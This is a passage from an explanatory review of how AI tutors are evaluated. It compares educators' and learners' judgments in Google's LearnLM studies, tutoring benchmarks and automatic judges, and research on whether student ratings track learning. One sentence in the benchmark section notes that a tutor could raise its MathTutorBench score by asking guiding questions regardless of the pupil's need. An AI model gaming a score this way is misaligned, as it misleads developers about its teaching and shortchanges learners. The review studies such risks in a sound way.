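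Two items in the educators' rubric reflected the change. The final version scored lower than an earlier one on whether the tutor "does not give away answers too quickly", but higher on whether it avoids asking too many questions or withholding information unproductively. Jurenka and colleagues call these two criteria naturally opposed. A developer who had tracked only the first would have recorded a decline in teaching quality and perhaps reversed the change.

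Both statements describe something educators value, so the trade-off exists within their idea of good teaching as well as between educators and learners. In the homework example, a teacher who approves of a hint about multiplying out the bracket may disapprove of the fourth hint in a row.

Learners had less chance to say that the tutor withheld too much. One of their seven questions was about how good the tutor was at *not* giving away solutions, which treats withholding as a virtue, and none was about whether it had held back too much. Their overall rating barely changed between the two versions, from 0.83 to 0.82. That suggests the change brought no great gain, although Google had also changed the tutor's underlying model in the meantime.

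### December 2024: educators play the learner

For its next report, *LearnLM*, Google replaced the paid learners with educators and organised the evaluation in three stages.

In the first stage, the team wrote 49 scenarios, drawing on requests from schools, education companies and Google's product groups. Each scenario specifies the learner's character, goal and opening message, what the learner should do during the conversation, and the tutor's system instructions.

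One scenario concerns a student whose Python program miscounts the vowels and consonants in a sentence. The student wants a quick fix, gives minimal replies and asks no questions. The tutor's instructions are written in the voice of a teacher, who forbids it to give the solution and threatens to "fire" it if it does. In classroom scenarios like this one, the tutor is supposed to obey the teacher whatever the student wants. Other scenarios have more motivated students, such as a nervous one practising algebra because the teacher calls on people at random.

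In the second stage, 168 educators acted out the scenarios, according to the methods section (the overview gives higher totals for both this stage and the next). All had advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors. Each took a short training course, passed a quiz and played the same learner with two unnamed tutors in random order. One tutor was always LearnLM, which by then was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training in following teaching instructions. The other was GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the ordinary Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each conversation had to last at least ten messages, counting both sides.

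In the third stage, 228 educators with similar qualifications reviewed the transcripts, about three reviewers for each pair. They scored each tutor on 29 statements about its teaching and then compared the two.

Reviewers preferred LearnLM to all three rival models. On a scale where zero means no preference, their average strength of preference was 31% over GPT-4o, 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The role-players also preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and either of the other two.

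The comparison between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative, because the two models differed only in the teaching data that Google had added to LearnLM. Reviewers who read the conversations saw an improvement, but educators who had taken part in them did not, on balance, find the tutor better. Google had trained LearnLM on people's judgments of how well replies followed teaching instructions, and it asked the reviewers to judge the same thing. Someone playing a student who wants working code has less reason to care whether the tutor followed the teacher's instructions.

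Google wrote in its public summary that pedagogy experts and testers preferred LearnLM over other models. The reviewers did, but the role-players preferred it over only one of the three rivals. Google Cloud, which sells the company's models to organisations, also advertises that pedagogical experts prefer LearnLM.

The role-players' comments help to explain their divided verdict. In a random sample of 203 explanations, 34% of people who preferred LearnLM mentioned whether the tutor gave away answers, compared with 19% of those who preferred a rival. Supporters of the rivals more often mentioned clarity, conversational style or the amount of information. One liked a rival because it "gave me everything I needed when I asked", and another found LearnLM "a bit patronizing". But one role-player thought LearnLM "too reticent to help" when the student clearly needed an answer, a criticism that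 a teacher could also make. Many role-players were evidently still judging as educators.

### A test with medical students

Google Research later described an addition to the report that used people closer to real learners. Eighteen medical students acted out 50 medical scenarios with LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nine physicians who teach medicine reviewed the conversations.

The physicians consistently preferred LearnLM on all five of their criteria. The students had no decisive preference, though their averages favoured LearnLM on all four of theirs. The sizes of these preferences don't clearly show another gap between learners and educators. The students' strongest preference, that LearnLM was more enjoyable, averaged 9.9%, while the physicians' preference for its teaching averaged 6.1%. The physicians' averages were probably more precise, because each conversation typically had three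 physician reviews and only one student's opinion.

Both groups therefore leaned towards LearnLM, and the students most liked the experience of using it. That counts against the assumption that a tutor which satisfies educators must be less pleasant for learners. However, the students were following a script. One scenario in *LearnLM* has the student ask for a quiz on jaundice in newborn babies and deliberately get the first answer wrong. A medical student who makes a planned mistake can judge whether the correction is clear, but not whether it would have cleared up a real misunderstanding.

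### May 2025: the arena

The team expanded the design in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). In an arena, people compare two unnamed models at a time, and the organisers rank the models from the results. The best-known one, Chatbot Arena, sends every message to both models. That doesn't suit tutoring, because a good tutor's questions change what the learner writes next, so Google's arena gave each tutor its own conversation.

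A pool of 189 educators and other teaching specialists acted out 49 scenarios in 1,333 match-ups. Each match-up consisted of two conversations, one with each of two models. Then 206 reviewers assessed the transcripts, with an average of 3.2 reviews per match-up. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and two versions of GPT-4o, including the version then running in the ChatGPT app, labelled ChatGPT-4o.

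Google separated the two jobs because playing a student convincingly can conflict with evaluating a tutor. Both groups still judged whether the learner had achieved the learning goal. Educators playing the learner ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equal first, while reviewers ranked Gemini alone in first place. When asked which tutor had taught better, reviewers chose Gemini over ChatGPT-4o in 61% of the match-ups that had a winner, and over the other three models in 71% to 82%.

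The team attributed the shift to a tension between what students find helpful at the time and what teaches them well. "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," one educator wrote after a conversation with ChatGPT-4o. "As a tutor, not good at all!"

This educator gave opposite verdicts on the same conversation, so a change of perspective alone can change a verdict. But this is only one comment, and others suggest a different conclusion. An English specialist who played a student short of time was "a bit stunned" that the tutor had adjusted and compromised, a remark the team included among its examples of unusually warm feedback on Gemini. A tutor can apparently please someone in the learner's role by responding to the deadline without simply handing over the work.

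### Did the role change the verdict?

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Judging by the numbers of scenarios, role-players and match-ups, Gemini took part in every match-up and met each rival about 333 times. Over 333 comparisons, sampling error could shift an even split by about five percentage points either way. If reviewers favoured Gemini on the learning goal about as strongly as on teaching, the difference is too large to be noise, though this calculation understates the error because the same people made repeated judgments.

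It is harder to show that the learner's role was responsible, because several things changed between the two stages:

| | In the learner's role | As reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| People | A pool of 189 | A separate pool of 206 |
| Experience of the tutors | Talked to both | Read both transcripts |
| Opinions per match-up | One | 3.2 on average |
| Task before comparing them | Act as a particular student | Score the tutors on 25 criteria of good teaching |
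| Question | "In which conversation were you better able to achieve your learning goal?" | "Which tutor better helped the student achieve their learning goal?" |

The reviewers' pool may have contained stricter teachers. The reviewers also scored 25 criteria just before they chose, which may have made them think more about principles of good teaching. And the two groups may have understood the goal differently. The Python scenario from December lists the learning goal only as "Homework Help". A role-player could take that to mean a working program, and a reviewer could take it to mean understanding the mistake. They would then give different answers even if they agreed about what happened in the conversation.

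A better experiment would randomly assign educators to play the learner or read the transcript, and ask both groups the same question at the same point. It could also have role-players reread their own conversations later as reviewers. The three LearnLM reports contain no such test. The December evaluation found a similar difference between role-players and reviewers, but it separated the two groups in the same way, so it has the same problem.

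Even if Google had isolated the effect of role, the finding would be about educators imagining themselves as learners. Role-play does let the same "student" try two tutors, and it covers situations that might seldom arise by chance. In December, reviewers judged that the role-player had followed the scenario in 93.2% of the transcripts, but this doesn't show that the scenarios reflected how real students behave.

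An educator playing a learner can't find out whether an explanation of loops works if they already understand loops, and they have no assignment due or mark at stake. This could skew the results in either direction. Educators who still think partly like teachers will make learners and educators look more alike than they are, while those who play a caricature of a lazy student will exaggerate the difference.

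The December rule about ten messages also removed the learner's freedom to leave, which is another part of how learners judge a tutor. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* argues that Socratic questioning works partly because students trust and respect their teacher, whereas they tend to treat an AI system as a service. So a reviewer may admire a patient series of questions that a real student would have abandoned after the second. The team suggests that AI tutors may need their own teaching methods, yet it also asked reviewers which tutor was more like a very good human one.

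Google also had a stake in the outcome. It wrote the scenarios, developed the rubrics with outside specialists, trained the tutor to follow the kind of instructions the scenarios contained, and ran the comparison. Hiding the models' names prevented educators from favouring a brand, but it could not correct for scenarios that happened to suit Google's model. In December, LearnLM was the newest entrant by about two months. These conditions weaken the claim that Gemini was the best tutor more than they weaken the finding that role-players and reviewers judged differently. Google had no obvious reason to want that difference, and it published the role-players' verdicts even though they were less flattering.

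### Newer evaluations

Researchers outside the large AI companies have used parts of this design. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), annotators with teaching experience compared human and AI tutors in text conversations without knowing which was which. The study removes the developer's interest in the result but leaves out learners' opinions.

*An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025) describes an evaluation in which students and teachers gave their own views instead of playing a role. Both groups used the tutor in class for 30 to 45 minutes on a software engineering course. They then answered the same 12 questions about whether the tutor was useful and easy to use, and whether they would use one like it again. Teachers answered four more questions. The course used only one tutor, so the evaluation couldn't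 test whether students and teachers would choose different ones.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) goes beyond role-play and reports a trial of Google's tutor, LearnLM, with real pupils in British classrooms, with human tutors supervising. However, *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), which tested a tutor with students on a university course, describes earlier research with human participants as mostly small, short or limited to a single feature.

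## Whose judgment do tutoring benchmarks and automatic judges carry?

Google needed hundreds of educators for its later comparisons, and the results applied only to the models it tested. Few developers can repeat that every time they change a tutor. Many instead use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items and a fixed way to score them. To make one, researchers collect tutoring conversations that stop just before the tutor replies, write criteria for a good reply, and have people use them to label or compare replies. They may then train or instruct a language model to produce the same labels. Anyone can then score a new tutor without asking a person, but the scores still reflect the judgment of the people who labelled the original replies.

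### From three questions to a scoring model

In *The AI Teacher Test*, Tack and Piech (2022) compared teachers' replies in excerpts from real online English lessons with replies from two early language models, Blender and GPT-3. For each pair of replies, raters chose which was more likely to come from a teacher, which showed more understanding of the student, and which helped the student more. The 120 raters were recruited through Prolific and didn't have to be teachers or language learners. They favoured the real teacher on all three questions, most clearly on helpfulness. The teacher's average Bradley–Terry score for helpfulness was 0.75 above Blender's and 0.93 above GPT-3's, equivalent to winning about 68% and 72% of comparisons. The lessons came from an existing archive, and the students who took them did not rate the replies.

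A year later, BEA, a workshop on language technology in education, used the same three questions in a competition. Tack, Kochmar and colleagues (2023), in *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses*, recruited 298 raters who worked in education or training. They rated the real teacher below the three best AI systems, reversing the earlier result. Tack and colleagues suggest that the change of raters may be responsible, since some of the new raters found the teacher's typos and lower-case messages unprofessional. But the AI systems had also improved, so we can't tell from the two studies how much the change of raters mattered. It is also unclear whether a student chatting with the teacher would have minded the typos.

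Because human rating is expensive, people rated only three systems, which automatic measures had selected. But a program that answered "Hello" to everything got the best score on two of those measures. One of the two predicted how many upvotes a reply would get, so it reflected the judgment of people voting on online comments, who were not thinking about teaching.

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) replaced the three broad questions with eight narrower ones, including whether a reply reveals the answer. For the resulting benchmark, MRBench, four trained annotators answered most of these questions with "yes", "to some extent" or "no". Two annotators independently labelled 40 of the 192 conversations, and their average kappa was 0.71. Agreement between students and experts in the Michigan programming course was far lower, at 0.26, but the MRBench annotators had learned the same definitions,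 which makes agreement easier.

The maths conversations in MRBench come from two older collections, Bridge and MathDial. In Bridge, novice tutors taught real pupils online, and expert teachers later rewrote the novices' replies. In MathDial, teachers talked to simulated students, so there were no real learners who could be asked to judge the tutoring.

*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build automatic judges of AI tutors. Teams used a larger version of MRBench and tried to reproduce its human labels for whether the tutor recognised a mistake, said where it was, gave correct and relevant guidance, and made the next step clear. They were not asked to judge whether the tutor revealed the answer.

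Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, trained a reward model to score teaching. They made its training pairs largely by counting features:

f(reply) = number of desired features in the reply

Reply A counts as better than reply B if it scores higher. A guiding question counts in a reply's favour, and a reply that contains part of the worked solution is labelled as rejected. Macina and colleagues tested the reward model on 482 pairs from Bridge, each with a novice's reply and an expert's rewrite of it. The model scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. General language models acting as judges stayed below 70%, and reward models trained for ordinary chat did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the replies chat users like differ from those expert teachers write.

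The 84% is less informative about good teaching than it seems. Novices in Bridge tended to give answers away, and the experts tended to replace them with hints and questions. A reward model that had learned only to penalize giving away the answer could therefore do well on this test.

| Test | Who judged | What does well | Learners asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Teacher Test, 2022 | 120 online raters | Sounding like a teacher, understanding, helping | No |
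| BEA 2023 | 298 online raters working in education | The same | No |
| MRBench, 2024 | Four trained annotators | Eight features, including not revealing the answer | No |
| BEA 2025 | Human annotators of the larger MRBench | Recognising and locating a mistake, guidance, a clear next step | No |
| MathTutorBench, 2025 | Teachers and annotators, through a reward model | Guiding questions and hints, not parts of the solution | No |

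### Why no fixed amount of help is right

Learning scientists Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven described the assistance dilemma in 2007, in work on older tutoring software. Showing a learner the next step saves time and can prevent a misconception, but the learner doesn't practice finding the step. Withholding the step gives the learner that practice and reveals what they can do. But a learner who lacks the necessary knowledge may repeat the mistake or give up.

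Some invented numbers show why the best choice changes. Suppose a learner gains 10 points of learning from completing a step alone, 6 from completing it after a hint, and 2 from following it after the tutor has shown it. The expected gain is the chance of getting through the step multiplied by those points:

| Learner | No help | Hint | Shown the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly ready | 70% × 10 = **7.0** | 90% × 6 = 5.4 | 100% × 2 = 2.0 |
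| Partly there | 20% × 10 = 2.0 | 70% × 6 = **4.2** | 100% × 2 = 2.0 |
| Stuck | 5% × 10 = 0.5 | 20% × 6 = 1.2 | 95% × 2 = **1.9** |

A test that always ranks the hint above the step is correct for the first two learners but not for the third. Nor does it show that the first learner would have done better with no hint. A real tutor also has to guess which row the learner is in.

In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues (2026) object that most tutoring benchmarks reward one side of this dilemma regardless of the situation. MRBench penalises revealing the answer, and MathTutorBench's reward model learned to score scaffolding higher. Google's LearnLM rubric warns against both too much help and too little, but Zhang and colleagues consider it too vague about when each warning applies.

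The objection applies fairly to MathTutorBench's scoring rule, which uses the same list of desired features at every point in a conversation. Macina and colleagues' own results give it some support, since most general models scored worse in longer conversations. The researchers suggest that students may need something other than simple Socratic questioning by then. The objection applies less well to the four BEA 2025 questions, since a correct explanation and a hint can both count as guidance.

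### How TutorMoments decides what a learner needs

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, TutorMoments, in which the right response depends on the moment. They started with 462 transcripts of one-to-one online lessons, nearly all in maths, between American pupils in grades 2 to 7 and human tutors. Twenty-seven teachers, who had each taught maths for more than three years, read 122 of the transcripts. They marked 1,536 moments at which the tutor should have either scaffolded or "pushed for rigour", meaning made the task more demanding, for instance by asking a pupil to explain a correct answer.

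For each moment, several teachers described in their own words what the situation called for, what the tutor did and how well it worked. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, converted the descriptions of the situation into labels. One researcher checked 200 of the labels and found 96% correct. A majority vote then decided each moment's label. This produced 738 moments for scaffolding and 260 for rigour, and the benchmark uses 260 of each.

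The teachers often disagreed. When more than one of them commented on whether a moment called for scaffolding, they were unanimous 68% of the time, compared with 63% for rigour. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to real differences in professional judgment and partly to teachers having slightly different points in the conversation in mind. The benchmark treats the majority vote as the single correct answer even when teachers were divided, and it drops ties.

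To test an AI tutor, the researchers give it the transcript up to the chosen moment and let it continue for three replies. Another Claude model plays the pupil. Claude Opus 4.8 then describes what the tutor did and decides whether it scaffolded, pushed for rigour or "over-scaffolded" by doing too much of the pupil's thinking. A tutor succeeds if it scaffolds at a scaffolding moment, or pushes for rigour at a rigour moment, without over-scaffolding.

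Seven models succeeded at between 2% and 22% of the rigour moments when their instructions said only to draw on knowledge of great tutoring, and at 40% to 83% when the instructions explained the trade-off. Much of their poor performance therefore came from instructions that didn't explain what the teachers wanted. The human tutors succeeded at 18%, but the teachers had been looking for missed opportunities, so these moments don't represent the tutors' usual work.

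In human lessons set aside for checking, Claude Opus 4.8, the automatic judge, found 90% of the scaffolding that teachers had described but only 55% of the pushes for rigour. It was also one of the seven tutors being tested, so it scored its own replies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may favour their own outputs.

TutorMoments answers the objection about fixed rules, but its labels still come from educators. Pupils influence the labels only through what they said in the lesson. For example, one teacher thought a tutor should have pushed for rigour because the pupil had said they didn't need help. Nobody asked the pupils afterwards whether they had been bored, lost or close to understanding. Zhang and colleagues have also not yet tested whether tutors that score well produce more learning.

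### A reply that reveals a step

In the earlier example, a pupil is solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The pupil has written 3x − 4 after each of two hints about the bracket, and now types that this is stupid and they want to stop. One reply could acknowledge the effort, explain that the 3 must multiply the 4 as well, write out 3x − 12, and ask what to do about the 2x on the other side. Another could ask what the 3 in front of the bracket means.

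The tests would probably treat these replies differently:

| Test | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MathTutorBench | Prefers the question | The first reply contains part of the solution |
| The four BEA 2025 questions | Prefer the first reply | It names the mistake, says where it is and gives a next step |
| TutorMoments | Depends on the teachers and the automatic judge | The moment probably calls for scaffolding, but showing a key step may count as over-scaffolding |

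The first reply may well be the right move, since two hints have failed, the pupil is about to leave, and most of the equation is still to be solved. But it could be a mistake, because the pupil may be supposed to practise multiplying out brackets, and may be frustrated without being stuck. The pupil may know which it is, just as the Michigan students knew what their hints had missed. Otherwise, the best evidence would be whether the pupil can multiply out the next bracket alone. An educator's label on a similar reply in another conversation shows neither what this pupil knows nor whether they can do the next bracket.

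### Checking an automatic judge against people

Researchers usually validate an automatic judge by setting aside some replies that people have labelled, having the judge label them too, and counting how often its labels match theirs. They should then compare that rate with how often people agree with each other.

In *AITutor-EvalKit*, Naeem, Maurya and colleagues (2025) trained a small judge on MRBench and tested it on the four BEA questions. The judge matched the human annotators' labels 72% of the time, compared with 66% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 47% for Prometheus 2, an open model designed for judging. It was weakest on borderline replies and tended to answer "yes" when the annotators had said "to some extent" or "no".

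Fourteen people then tried the judges on ten conversations. Most said they agreed with the small judge's scores more than half the time, but that is a low threshold, and they were reporting an impression rather than a count. The conversations were about school maths, yet all 14 participants had or were studying for a postgraduate degree, and 11 had teaching experience. The participants also rated individual replies, calling 37 helpful, 27 partly helpful and 31 unhelpful. Naeem and colleagues broke these ratings down by tutor but did not report whether the helpful replies had received higher automatic scores. That comparison would have been better evidence of how the scores relate to perceived helpfulness than the participants' general impression of the judge.

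Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) checked their judge more thoroughly in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. They asked 16 American professors of contract law to write short answers to questions that students might bring to office hours. The professors then compared unlabelled answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They preferred the answers of two Google AI systems to their colleagues' in about 75% of comparisons, and flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, against 12% of those written by professors. The professors had aimed to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and had done no research, so the AI answers were compared with quick replies rather than the best teaching the professors could offer.

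Salinas and colleagues wanted to rank newer models without recruiting the professors again, so they instructed Llama-4 Maverick, a model from Meta, to choose between answers as an experienced contracts professor would. To check it, they measured how often each professor and the model each matched the majority vote of the other professors on the same pairs of answers. The model matched the majority about as often as the most typical professor did, and more often than most of the professors. The researchers then used it to judge 42,652 new pairs, and it ranked every AI system above the human instructors. The law students the answers were meant for did not vote at any stage.

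This is good evidence that Llama-4 Maverick can stand in for these professors, but it leaves open whether their favourite answers teach students more, as Salinas and colleagues themselves point out. Suppose educators pick the reply that produces more learning in a share e of pairs, and an automatic judge agrees with the educators in a share a. If the judge's departures from the educators are unrelated to the educators' own mistakes, the judge picks the better reply in

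a × e + (1 − a)(1 − e)

of pairs. With a = 0.84 and an invented e of 0.70, that comes to 64%. A perfect copy of the educators (a = 1) would reach 70%. If the educators did no better than a coin toss (e = 0.5), the judge would be right half the time however closely it copied them. A judge can smooth out one educator's careless choices by following the majority, but it will also reproduce any mistake that most educators share.

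Educators also do not share a single standard for a judge to reproduce. Among the contract law answers, those with more questions and scaffolding phrases were less likely to win, while longer answers were more likely to. MathTutorBench's reward model learned nearly the opposite preference from school maths. The difference may be reasonable, since an adult who asks a professor a quick question after class usually wants an answer. But a developer who used either judge in the other setting would be applying the wrong educators' preferences, even if the judge had an excellent validation score.

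### The case for benchmarks made by educators

The alternatives to benchmarks also have serious problems. A trial that measures learning takes weeks or months and needs consent, privacy safeguards and enough learners to detect a difference. By the time it ends, the developer may have replaced the model. Human ratings are quicker, but a new group of raters may apply a different standard, as may have happened between 2022 and 2023. A benchmark gives every tutor the same conversations and criteria, so a developer can see whether today's version is worse than yesterday's.

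Benchmarks also protect learners by screening out tutors that shouldn't be tested on them, such as one that can't find a mistake in a pupil's algebra. Macina and colleagues present MathTutorBench as a way to choose which models to test with learners, not as a substitute for those tests.

This defence is convincing for criteria such as correctness, where educators have a clear advantage and the right answer doesn't depend on the learner's mood or goals. It is weaker for judging how much help a tutor should give. If a benchmark wrongly approves a tutor that withholds too much, a later trial with learners may expose the error, but a tutor wrongly rejected for sometimes showing a step never reaches a trial. Macina and colleagues also warn that developers may train models to exploit the scoring. A tutor could raise its MathTutorBench score by asking guiding questions whether or not the pupil can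 answer them. Developers could reduce these risks by requiring correctness for entry to a trial and including tutors that give different amounts of help.

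## Does the tutoring that students prefer teach them more?

Developers testing a tutor on learners usually ask for a rating, because that takes seconds while a delayed test takes weeks. If learners gave their highest ratings to the tutoring that taught them most, developers could rely on those ratings, and the learner–educator gap would matter much less. The best-known evidence against relying on them comes from university physics classes several years before ChatGPT.

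### A physics class that taught more and felt worse

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, ran an experiment in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of each course, they randomly split the students into two groups for two class meetings. One group had a lecture on static equilibrium while the other had an active class on it, and the groups swapped for the second meeting, on fluids. Each of the two instructors taught one lecture and one active class, so neither a better instructor nor a stronger group could explain a consistent difference between the methods.

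In the lecture, the instructor solved sample problems while students filled in the solutions on a handout. Students in the active class had the same handout but first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked round asking questions. The instructor then gave them the same full solution the lecture group saw. The crucial difference was that the active class attempted each problem before seeing how to solve it.

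After each class, students said how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question multiple-choice test, which a researcher had written without seeing the teaching materials. Among the 149 students who completed the study, test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class, but students' feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. Students also rated the teaching in the lecture more highly and more strongly wanted all their physics classes taught that way.

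Suppose we pick one student at random from each kind of class. If the scores follow bell curves, the student from the lecture would report more learning about 65% of the time and do worse on the test about 63% of the time. If a developer trained a reward model on these reports and used it to train a tutor, the tutor would learn to lecture.

The paper describes a strong negative correlation between how much students felt they had learned and how much they learned, but these figures don't support so strong a claim. Half the results came from each method, so the change of method contributes only 0.25 × (−0.56) × 0.46, or about −0.06, to the correlation across students. Within either class, the students who felt they had learned most may still have scored highest. But students' feelings were misleading about which method taught more, which is the comparison a developer needs. The test also came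 straight after class, so it didn't measure what students remembered later.

### Why effort can feel like failure

A pupil who watches a tutor multiply out 3(x − 4) may find every line obvious and wrongly conclude that they could have done it themselves. Trying it alone and writing 3x − 4 would be less comfortable, but they would find out that they can't do it yet.

Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily people take something in. Deslauriers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Students thought they would remember less from the awkward lecturer, but they recalled just as much. In the physics courses, students who thought the instructor was effective reported learning about half a standard deviation more. Interviews showed that by "effective" they mainly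 meant clear, organised and smooth. After the researchers controlled for students' opinion of the instructor, the teaching method made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned.

Of the 17 students the researchers interviewed about the experiment, 15 found the active class disjointed, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and 16 found the lecture easier to follow and more enjoyable. They were probably right about all of this, but they mistakenly took the difficulty of the active class as evidence that they weren't learning. Beginners are especially likely to make this mistake because judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one. In the physics courses, the feeling of learning matched test scores somewhat better among students who already knew more physics.

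The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in the 1990s for conditions that make practice slower or more error-prone but improve later memory or transfer. Examples include spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problem, and recalling an idea instead of rereading it. Solving ten similar equations in a row feels productive because each is easier than the last. Mixing them with other problems feels worse, but it makes the pupil practise choosing a method as well as carrying it out. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of research, similarly warns that students may fail to develop higher-order thinking if they use AI to bypass the struggle of learning a skill.

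A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. So when learners rate a demanding tutor poorly, the tutor may be making them do useful work, or it may just be bad at explaining, and a developer can't tell which from the rating alone.

Deslauriers and colleagues also tried telling students about the illusion. The instructor of another physics course that used active learning spent 20 minutes near the start explaining the evidence for the method and why a smooth lecture can mislead. At the end of the semester, more than 65% of students said they felt more positive about the effectiveness of active learning, and 75% said the talk had made them more favourable to it. The researchers report no comparison group, and students may come to like active learning anyway once they see their marks. The talk also promoted one method, and may have left students no better at telling useful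 difficulty from poor teaching. A student who has learned that effort helps learning could even overrate a tutor that is merely hard to use.

The preference for lectures can last for a whole course, though it is milder. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. Most students in both kinds of course were satisfied with their learning. As the title suggests, how instructors run the activities helps explain the difference in perceived learning.

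### Do highly rated professors teach more?

Some universities were asking students to rate their teachers as early as the 1920s, so there is far more research on these ratings than on AI tutors. The standard method compares the many sections of a large course, which have different teachers but the same final exam. If students recognise good teaching, the sections that rate their teachers highest should also do best in the exam.

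In 1981, Peter Cohen combined 68 such studies and found a correlation of 0.43, which universities have cited since to defend student evaluations. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) argue in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* that this figure came largely from small studies. Each section counts as one data point, and many studies had only a few sections. With five sections, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to report very large correlations. Two of the studies Cohen combined had five sections each and found correlations of 0.90 and −0.80.

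A 2009 analysis by Dennis Clayson found an average correlation between students' ratings of teaching and their learning of 0.33 when every study counted equally, but only 0.13 when larger studies counted for more. Uttl and colleagues adjusted Cohen's data for the effect of small studies and got 0.27. When they added newer research, they found no significant correlation.

They also argue that students can hardly be good judges because weaker students overestimate their own ability, but this argument is less convincing than the data. If weak students overestimate themselves equally in every section, all the average ratings rise together and the best teacher still ranks first. Ratings mislead when the error depends on the teaching, as it did at Harvard.

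Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records from the United States Air Force Academy to follow students into their next courses. The academy randomly assigns students to professors and requires them to take later courses that build on the first. All students in introductory calculus took the same exams, and the professors marked them jointly, so a generous marker couldn't raise the scores of just one class.

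Professors with higher student ratings tended to get better results in introductory calculus (a correlation of 0.36 between the rankings) but worse results in the later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in the later courses had the sixth-best ratings. Less experienced professors tended to get better results in the introductory course, and more senior professors in the later ones. A professor one standard deviation above average raised a student's scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

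Correlations like these are easier to interpret as the chance of making the right choice. If ratings and learning follow bell curves and have a correlation r, then the higher-rated of two randomly chosen teachers is also the one whose students learned more with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where the arcsine is in radians. Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time.

| Evidence | Measure of learning | Correlation with ratings | Chance that the higher-rated teacher taught more |
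|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, 1981 | Exam in the same course | 0.43 | 64% |
| Cohen's data, adjusted by Uttl and colleagues | Exam in the same course | 0.27 | 59% |
| Clayson, 2009, larger studies counting for more | Exam in the same course | 0.13 | 54% |
| Carrell and West | Results in the same course | 0.36 | 62% |
| Carrell and West | Results in later courses | −0.31 | 40% |

Even the most favourable estimate would lead a university to the wrong one of two teachers more than a third of the time.

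Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, which had randomly assigned its 1998 intake to classes. Students gave lower ratings to teachers whose classes did better in later courses, and higher ratings to teachers whose classes got high marks in the teacher's own exam. Ratings also fell on cold and rainy days. Braga and colleagues explain the results with a model in which students rate the whole experience, including what they gained and how much effort it took. Good teachers demand effort, which weaker students find harder. As the model predicts, classes with more high-ability students gave ratings closer to teachers' real effectiveness.

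On this account, students who give a course a low rating may be honestly reporting that it took a lot of work, and the university is mistaken to treat the rating as a measure of learning.

### The defence of student ratings

Supporters of student evaluations point out that students attend the classes, while a colleague may see one class or none. Evaluations are also cheap, make teachers accountable and give students a say. Even Uttl and colleagues, who would stop using evaluations to measure teaching effectiveness, say that using them as private feedback for teachers is uncontroversial.

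The studies of later courses have weaknesses too. Carrell and West acknowledge that students who got a poor grade from a weak first professor might work harder afterwards. Their later success would then make that professor look more effective than they were. Professors at the academy also saw the exam in advance, so some may have raised first-course results by teaching to the test. In that case, both the exam and the ratings would be flawed measures of learning.

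The academy also required every student to continue in the subject. Carrell and West cite research at another university in which students' opinion of a professor affected whether they dropped the course and whether they took more courses in the subject. Students who leave a subject stop learning it, so a popular professor may help them learn more by keeping them in it. The Air Force study couldn't measure this benefit because its students weren't allowed to leave. Most people can stop using an AI tutor at any time, so this benefit may matter more for AI tutors than for professors.

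### Practising maths with GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) compared GPT-4 tutors with no AI among nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised problems, and then they took an exam without notes or AI.

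Classes practised in one of three ways. Some had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface with a short instruction to act as a tutor. A third group had GPT Tutor, whose instructions included the correct solutions and common mistakes for each problem and told it to give hints without revealing the answer. Adding the estimated effects to the textbook group's average gives these scores:

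| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without AI | Students' view of their exam performance, compared with the textbook group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% | – |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% | No significant difference |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% | Significantly better |

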